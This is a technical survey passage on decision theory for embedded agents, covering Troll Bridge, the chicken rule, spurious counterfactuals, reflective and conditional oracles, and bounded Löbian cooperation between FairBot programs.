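Demski finds this result harder to excuse than the one for agents that use proofs. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk that its logic is inconsistent. But the argument applies however small the loss is, so the agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still meant a gain of 10.

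Letting the agent cross at random to gain experience doesn't help, because the troll can count random crossings as dumb and blow up the bridge. Demski also claims, without giving the details, that a logical inductor, which improves its beliefs about mathematics over time, would eventually stop crossing. It might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and refuse from then on.

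An agent that learns only from rewards can also fail to cross if it starts pessimistic and the troll punishes its random crossings. If it starts optimistic, though, it crosses safely from the beginning. Demski therefore treats Troll Bridge as a problem for agents that reason logically.

He sees problems both with and without the chicken rule. Without it, agents fall for spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. The rule ensures that each action occurs in some model, but possibly only because the agent played chicken there, and this can lead to another bad Löbian proof. Troll Bridge might show that the rule doesn't achieve its purpose, or it might just be too hard a problem.

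### Is the agent making a mistake?

Several of Demski's readers defended the agent's reasoning. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Since only an inconsistent agent can prove its own consistency, the reader concluded, the bridge would blow up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that exposing the queen would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only poor players expose their queens, and a poor player would probably bungle the rest of the plan. This reasoning is mistaken because the player has to work out where a move leads before deciding that only a poor player would make it.

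The reader replied that the inference can be sensible. Someone whose skill varies from day to day, for example, might do well to avoid moves that look attractive to weak players and are especially bad for them. Demski agreed that a bad move can be evidence that worse ones will follow, but said this can't be the *only* reason for thinking the move bad. He accepted that the agent that uses only proofs might be sensible by this standard. He thought the agent with probabilities isn't, because it has no independent reason to be certain that crossing is a bad idea.

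A different commenter imagined the agent claiming that it can control whether PA is consistent. By this argument, PA would be inconsistent if a ball stopped and also kept rolling, or if an agent did something its source code rules out. Anyone who reasons in PA must allow for this possibility, since PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski objected that PA does prove that a statement and its negation are never both true, so an agent can be unsure whether PA is consistent without expecting to see contradictions in the world. He didn't find it absurd in principle that an action could affect the consistency of PA. But it seemed absurd to him for the agent to be certain that the bridge will collapse when the only reason to believe this is that the agent believes it. The belief also leads to worse results.

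Demski thinks the dispute depends on whether the agent can reasonably think it controls what PA proves. The order of the agent's queries weakens the case that it can. Both versions of Slepnev's agent reason correctly, and the conditionals they prove about crossing are true. Yet one is certain that it would be blown up and the other that it would be safe, although the troll responds only to whether PA is consistent, which is the same for both. A defender can reply that they are different programs, and that only one of them would have to be inconsistent to cross. But then the consequences of crossing depend on the order of two queries that have nothing to do with the bridge.

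Another reader suggested that these counterfactuals are right for an observer but not for the agent. An observer who knows the code of the agent that inspects crossing first, and sees it step onto the bridge, should expect an explosion. But while deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed that this was the problem he was describing. He compares the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. In a standard objection to that theory, a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to advise against smoking anyway, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. A proof-based agent also treats its action as new information, and refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of inconsistency.

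### What a better definition would need

Eisenstat's comparison with causal models suggests cutting the links between an action and the reasoning behind it. Soares and Fallenstein had considered a similar approach, using a graph with a node for each algorithm as well as for each physical event. To evaluate an action, they would change the output of the agent's algorithm and let the change spread through the graph. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the change reaches both players, because the same node determines what each does.

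Nobody knows how to draw such a graph in general. A method would have to recognise copies of the agent's algorithm even if they were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to represent an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. It is also unclear how a change should spread to algorithms that never mention the agent but act on an imperfect model of it.

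Fallenstein's universe shows that it can be hard to decide which facts a counterfactual should change. When we suppose that modal UDT takes action 1, it seems right to leave the facts about what S proves as they are. S doesn't refute action 1, so the agent would get the best outcome. Now consider a program that always returns 2. S does refute action 1 for this program. If we leave that fact unchanged too, action 1 leads to the worst outcome, although a program that always returns 1 would get the best. Here, what S proves about the program is more like a prediction, which should change with the action. A good definition would have to distinguish the two cases.

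Such a supposition is mathematically false even when S can't refute it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people reason about such cases without much difficulty. For example, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, much of the encryption on the Internet would fail. That claim would still seem right if someone proved that computers can't do this. Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of such reasoning may need to specify which laws of logic fail and how that affects other statements. They leave open whether a satisfactory general theory exists.

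The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, doesn't help when the supposition is impossible. On this account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where the supposition is true. If the supposition is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every consequence follows trivially. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that this can't be right, because an established branch of mathematics depends on counterfactuals with impossible suppositions. The examples concern three problems that no algorithm can solve: determining which sentences of first-order logic are valid, which programs halt, and which sentences of arithmetic are true.

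- If an algorithm could decide which sentences are valid, an algorithm could also decide which programs halt. This is true.
- If an algorithm could decide which sentences are valid, an algorithm could also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. This is false.

Computability theorists use oracles to establish which unsolvable problems are reducible to which others. For example, a machine with an oracle for validity can decide halting but not arithmetical truth. Jenny argues that computability theory would lose its subject matter if all counterfactuals with impossible suppositions were true, since every unsolvable problem would then be reducible to every other. Jenny's alternative adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals and uses the mathematics of computability to determine which of those worlds are most similar to the actual one.

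This shows that a counterfactual can suppose something impossible and still be clearly true or false. It helps that computability theorists can specify exactly what the machine gains and leave the rest of it unchanged. A change to an agent that is part of its universe cannot be isolated this cleanly, because a disguised copy of the agent may be anywhere in the code of U(), and some proofs about the agent may influence what it does.

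Uncertainty alone doesn't supply the missing definition. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. There is now a definite answer to what would happen if the agent went right, but if it always goes left because of that answer, its reasoning has failed in much the same way as on the bridge.

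In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader suggested that an agent could stop thinking before it found the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replied that the proof is short, but an agent needs some time before its beliefs are reliable, so there may be no good moment to stop. An agent that returned to its earlier beliefs would either forget why or keep some trace of what it had learned.

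Demski's own proposal is for the agent to learn counterfactuals from experience. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to cross the next one safely. Its expectations would have to be accurate for the actions it takes, but they could contradict what S proves about the actions it doesn't take. A reader objected that the agent would be ignoring a proof that its expectations were wrong. Demski accepted this, because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implications will refuse to cross.

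## Weaker oracles and bounded proof searches, 2015 to 2026

A provability oracle works best when only one player has one. If a second player also consults an oracle, that player's action depends on answers that can't be proved in S. Benson-Tilsen's 2014 results rely on the assumption that every action has a provable utility, and he remarked that this assumption can fail in games. An agent can't rule out by proof that the other player's oracle answers yes to every question, as the oracle would if PA were inconsistent. The agent may therefore be unable to prove the outcome of any of its own actions.

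From 2015 on, some researchers looked for an oracle that can answer questions about the programs that use it. Others returned to ordinary programs and worked out what a limited proof search can still achieve.

### Two players with provability oracles

A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* sorted games by difficulty. Games between identical players with identical payoffs were easy, games between different algorithms seemed moderately difficult, and for games with different payoffs there was "no foothold at all".

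A reader proposed a test case in which the two players use different algorithms. Slepnev's agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a "matcher", which cooperates if S proves that both players make the same move and otherwise defects. Slepnev first argued that his agent would give up and the matcher would defect. He reasoned that since S can't prove that the agent won't play chicken, it can't prove that the players act alike. The reader replied that by this reasoning S couldn't even prove that the agent acts like itself, and that the matcher was supposed to follow the chicken rule too. Slepnev withdrew the argument.

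The discussion produced a lemma that if one player plays chicken, all players who follow the rule do. This is because whether S refutes a player's first or second action depends only on whether S is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency, which is the same for every player.

The thread did not settle the game, but an answer follows from the level table. The calculation below is not from the thread. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Any player with the chicken rule checks cooperation before defection.

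| Level | Agent against a matcher with the chicken rule | Agent against a matcher without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 1 | Both defect | Agent defects, matcher cooperates |
| 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| 3 and above | Both cooperate | Agent gives up, matcher defects |

If the matcher has the rule, the players act alike at levels 0 and 1, so from level 2 on S proves that they match. Cooperating then provably gives the agent a utility of 2, and defecting 1. A matcher without the rule still cooperates at level 1, where the agent plays chicken by defecting. Defecting gives the agent 3 at level 1 and 1 at level 2, so it has no provable utility from level 3 on. Slepnev's first answer was therefore right for a matcher without the rule, and it is also right for one that has the rule but inspects defecting first.

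Two players with oracles can cooperate, but only if they happen to do the same thing in models where PA is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each correctly predicts the other, one of them makes a losing choice it could have avoided. If they try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the oracle.

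A reflective oracle takes a program M and a number p, and answers yes if the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with fresh randomness for each call. M returns 0 or 1, may flip coins, and may call the same oracle.

This is enough to handle a program that asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes through the possible answers. If the oracle always says yes, the program always returns 0, and if it always says no, the program always returns 1, so both answers are wrong. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the definition allows a random answer.

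A provability oracle avoids the same paradox by giving fixed answers that S can't predict. Programs that use a reflective oracle can query it about one another directly, but this requires the oracle to randomize some answers when the queried probability equals the threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists. They also gave a more elementary proof for finite sets of questions, which turns the questions into a game. Each question has a player who chooses between 1 and 0. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M returns 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is p. The player therefore prefers 1 when the probability is greater than p, prefers 0 when it is smaller, and is indifferent when they are equal, which matches the definition of the oracle. Since M may call the oracle several times, additional players supply independent copies of each answer. If there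 are n questions and each program makes at most B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The oracle answers each question with the probabilities that the question's player uses in the equilibrium.

The 2015 definition covers only programs that halt with probability 1. Later versions also cover programs that may run forever, by assigning the probability of not halting to output 0 or 1. A program can recover the resulting probability by binary search, querying the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

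### Agents with a reflective oracle

To choose between two actions, 0 and 1, the agent needs a program W(a) that describes what happens if it takes action a. It then asks the oracle about a program E, which returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

where u is a utility between 0 and 1. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent can take the oracle's answer as its action.

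In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the 10, with utility 1, and action 0 be taking the 5, with utility 0.5. E returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the 10. No spurious counterfactual can arise here, because the designer has specified in W what each action leads to.

W describes causal consequences: it replaces the agent's output with a and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, including any other program that predicts the agent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that several such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so an agent defects even against an exact copy of itself. The proof-based agents cooperate with their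 copies, which was one reason for building them.

One attempted repair keeps the world program intact and overwrites the oracle's answer to the agent's question. The agent calculates what happens if that answer is always 1 and if it is always 0. Every copy that asks the same question gets the same overwritten answer, so the agent cooperates with a copy and takes one box in a simple version of Newcomb's problem. But the overwritten oracle may no longer be reflective, so the change doesn't reach programs that ask a different question. If the predictor asks the oracle what the agent returns, instead of repeating the agent's question, its prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes.

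It would be better to change the whole oracle so that it is reflective again and gives the new answer, but such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a program always returns 1, no reflective oracle can answer that it probably returns 0. The chicken rule solves the corresponding problem for proofs, but no comparable rule was available for reflective oracles.

Most later research has used reflective oracles for learning agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends them for versions of AIXI that are part of their environment, mainly because some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. One can stop the resulting agent at any time and use its best guess so far. *Limit-Computable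 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) goes beyond programs that return only 0 or 1 and applies the oracles to players who reason about one another without necessarily knowing the game.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the oracle only for prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining many hypotheses about its source, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. Ideally, the predictor would itself be one of the hypotheses, so that it could model a world that contains predictors like it. This fails with a deterministic oracle, because the best predictor for the hypotheses that use the oracle needs a stronger oracle, and the best predictor for those that use the stronger oracle needs one stronger still. Modal UDT has a similar problem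 with "evil" problems, where each stronger theory solves the old problem but fails on a new one. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for the hypotheses that use the oracle is itself one of those hypotheses.

Kusum shows why this matters with a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the pattern, because someone can use its own forecasts to choose odd bits that mislead it. The reflective predictor does learn it:

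1. Take a second predictor that is certain of the repetition at even positions and copies the first predictor's forecasts at odd ones.
2. The second predictor is computable from the first one's forecasts, so it is among the first one's hypotheses.
3. The first predictor therefore gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the second one gives it. Suppose that the fraction is 1/1,000.
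4. The two agree on the odd bits. On a sequence that follows the rule, the product of the first predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits thus never falls below 1/1,000.
5. It can give a correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most nine times, since ten halvings give 1/1,024. By the same argument with numbers closer to 1, its probabilities for the correct even bits approach 1.

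Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit. The result doesn't settle whether the ordinary predictor, suitably normalized, learns random patterns of this kind.

The works from 2025 and 2026 all build on reflective oracles and not on provability oracles.

### Conditional oracles

Kusum's predictor gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so it never has to condition on something it considers impossible. An agent that is certain of its own action has to do this when it evaluates the alternatives. *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* deals with this case for evidential decision theory (EDT). If an EDT agent is certain that it will take the 5, it may value taking the 10 at 0 and therefore take the 5, which makes its certainty correct.

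The post observes that this equilibrium is very unstable. If the agent assigns any positive probability to taking the 10, its estimate for the 10 is exactly right. So the solution is to rule out equilibria that exist only when that probability is exactly zero.

A conditional oracle compares conditional probabilities, such as the chance of winning given one action and the chance given another. For a finite set of programs there are finitely many possible oracles, each a list of answers. The construction uses probability distributions over these oracles:

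- A distribution is *fully mixed* if every possible oracle has a positive probability.
- One distribution leads to another if the second answers questions about the first correctly. When a question conditions on an event of probability zero, the answer has to be a limit of correct answers about fully mixed distributions, or an average of such limits.
- A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself. The post proves that one always exists.

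Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem wins if it takes the 10 and loses if it takes the 5. Under any fully mixed distribution, it takes each bill with positive probability. Its chance of winning is 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5, so the correct answer always favors the 10, as do limits and averages of these answers. The agent therefore takes the 10 with certainty under every reflective distribution.

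One commenter summarized the idea as a requirement that the oracle be both always right and a limit of slightly wrong oracles. The counterfactual worlds are then those in which the oracle is slightly wrong and the agent occasionally takes the worse action. For a proof-based agent with the chicken rule, the counterfactual worlds are models with nonstandard proofs. Both constructions allow a small error in order to include an action the agent never takes, and both can fail if the error has other effects.

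With conditional oracles, this happens when a decision has several stages. To handle three actions, the post splits the agent in two. The first part either takes the first action or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. The post initially claimed that this worked and proved it for bills worth 5, 10 and 15, but its author later found a counterexample. Suppose the first part can take 0 or pass control, and the second can then take 1/2 or 1. In one reflective equilibrium, the first part always passes control and the second always takes 1/2.

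For example, suppose that in a nearby fully mixed distribution, the second part would take 1 in one case out of a thousand, and the first part takes 0 in nine-tenths of those cases. The expected utility is only 0.1 given that the second part would take 1, but close to 1/2 given that it would take 1/2. The second part therefore takes 1/2, because of a response that has probability zero in the limit. The author considered this a serious problem for decisions made in stages and for games in which all players share a payoff, and suggested questions with more than two possible answers as a fix.

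A commenter asked whether the agent could instead take the 10 whenever its model of the world gives that action probability zero, as the chicken rule would suggest. The reply was that testing whether a probability is exactly zero leads back to the liar paradox, because an agent that takes an action if and only if the probability of taking it is zero has no consistent probability for that action. A proof-based agent can follow the corresponding rule, taking the action exactly when S proves that it won't, because S is incomplete. S has no such proof, so the agent doesn't take the action.

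### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

None of these oracles can run on a computer, though some can be approximated. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also assume a proof search without limits. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked what happens to FairBot when its proof search has to stop somewhere:

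```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    if S has a proof of at most k characters that
       opponent(FairBot_k) = cooperate:  cooperate
    else:  defect
```

Two copies that play each other both cooperate if the proof search limit k is large enough. Each seems to wait for the other, so it looks as if both will reach the limit without finding a proof, and defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

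The ordinary form of Löb's theorem can't show this, because it doesn't bound the length of the resulting proof. Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a limit f(k) that grows with k. If S proves, for all k, that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths, using a smaller limit g(k):

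1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. S can then also prove that the proof exists, at a somewhat greater length.
3. Combining the two proofs with the definition of L(k) gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it is shorter than f(k), so p(k) is true by assumption.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L(k) has a proof within g(k), then p(k). This is what L(k) states, so S has proved L(k) for all large k.
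5. That proof is a single text of fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to write down k, which takes about log k digits. For large k, the result is within g(k).
6. L(k) therefore has a proof within g(k), and p(k) follows from step 4.

The theorem needs the parameter k because of step 5. One general argument covers infinitely many cases, and the length of the proof for each case grows only as fast as the number of digits in k. How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is described in the language of S. Critch expects the increase to be proportional to the proof's length for realistic proof systems, in which case any f that grows faster than log k is enough.

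For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's assumption holds with f(k) = k.

Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, searching up to a limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair agents, identical or not, cooperate if both their limits are above some threshold, even if one limit is far greater than the other. Earlier programs of this kind, such as one that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to the opponent's code made them defect.

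Suppose the two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so from a causal point of view each would do better to print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

Bounded Löb theorems recover the cooperation that the oracle agents reach by proving things about one another. Critch expected other agents from the unbounded setting, and perhaps every theorem of provability logic, to have bounded counterparts, but did not prove it. The theorem about FairBot doesn't cover PrudentBot, for instance, because PrudentBot relies on a stronger theory to show that a particular proof doesn't exist.

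The theorem also doesn't give a bounded agent consistent counterfactual theories, because FairBot_k halts and S therefore refutes the action it doesn't take. The theorem can lead to harmful proofs as easily as useful ones. For example, it extends the Löbian argument for taking the 5 to agents with bounded proof searches, provided that S can prove the required facts about their search order.

### When the agent can out-think the predictor

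FairBot's larger limit does no harm because FairBot cooperates as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. But an agent that maximizes its own payoff, facing a FairBot with a much smaller limit, could check every proof that FairBot checks and work out FairBot's move. The agent then defects, because defecting gives it 1 more whatever FairBot does. FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the agent gets 1, when a program that always cooperates would have gotten 2.

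This is the Prisoner's Dilemma version of agent-simulates-predictor, the variant of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor. As a program, that variant can look like this:

```
U():
    if S has a proof of A()=1 of length at most N:  second = 1,000,000
    else:                                          second = 0
    if A() = 1:  return second
    else:        return second + 1,000
```

Let A() be Slepnev's agent of 2010, with a limit long enough to include a proof that retraces the predictor's entire search.

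1. That proof establishes what is in the second box. Call the amount b.
2. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking both boxes pays b + 1,000. If S is sound, the agent gets at least the highest value it finds, so it has to take both boxes.
3. If b were 1,000,000, the predictor would have found a proof that the agent takes one box, and S would have proved a falsehood.
4. So b is 0, and the agent gets 1,000.

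A program consisting only of "return 1" has a very short proof of its action and gets 1,000,000. The agent loses because, by the time it considers its options, it has already deduced what is in the box and treats that fact as fixed. It would do better to stop deducing earlier, but then it would need a way to tell which deductions to avoid.

A stronger formal theory doesn't help modal UDT against a predictor that fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. If the agent uses PA+k while the predictor still uses PA, the level table shows the same sequence of actions as when the agent uses PA, but delayed by k levels, and the agent still ends up taking the default action.

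One comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* classed the problem as slightly "unfair", along with Prisoner's Dilemmas between unequal players, and conceded that there was no good account of either. The payoff depends on both the action and how easy it is to prove. If a program takes one box only after a very long computation, its action may have no proof within N, in which case the second box is empty. But it would be odd to dismiss the problem for that reason, because any predictor with limited resources can predict some agents more easily than others.

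### The chicken rule rediscovered in 2023

The 2023 post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, first titled "Threatening to do the impossible", returned to a single agent without an oracle. It requires that for each action PA proves some utility, and then searches for proofs in order of length:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
            check every proof in PA of length n
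            if one of them proves A()≠a:  return a
            if one of them proves A()=a → U()=u for some u:
                store (a, u) and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored utility
```

The post claims that if the search for action a ends at length n, PA has no proof of A()≠a of length n or less. If there were one, the agent would find it and return a. PA can prove the result of any finite run, so it would also prove A()=a and be inconsistent. For every action, this argument assumes only that PA is consistent, whereas the argument for Slepnev's oracle agent needs a stronger assumption for the second action the agent inspects.

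As a result, the agent never relies on a false payoff derived by first refuting the action, since the refutation would be shorter than the derivation. According to the post, a false payoff might still have a short proof of another kind. Suppose that a spurious proof that taking the 10 is worth nothing has 200 symbols, and the natural proof that it is worth 10 has 300. Together they refute A()=10 in a proof of about 500 symbols, but the agent stops at 200 and stores the false value. The post suggests continuing the search for refutations for another 100 symbols or so, which isn't enough here. Slepnev's agent of March 2012, which searches up to 10^L symbols after finding proofs of length L, would find the refutation.

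In a half-serious version for humans, anyone who concludes while deliberating that they would definitely not jump into the lake has to jump in immediately.

Nesov replied that the idea already existed as the chicken rule. He added that the result for the provability logic version also holds without an oracle, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem. The response was enthusiastic about the bounded theorem and called the oracle "a bit 'cheating'", since it gives programs answers to questions that the formal system can't decide.

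A different forum proposal avoids proofs about the agent's own action. The agent evaluates taking the 5 by replacing itself with a program that takes the 5 in this one situation and otherwise behaves as before, then proving what that program earns. The replacement's action is fixed, so the problem from Löb's theorem doesn't arise. A commenter objected that this is essentially causal decision theory and might fail on problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver. A drawback acknowledged in the proposal is that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with readable source code, its agent defects against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. Each replacement makes the same move whatever the opponent does, so the opponent defects against all of them, and the agent calculates no benefit from cooperating.
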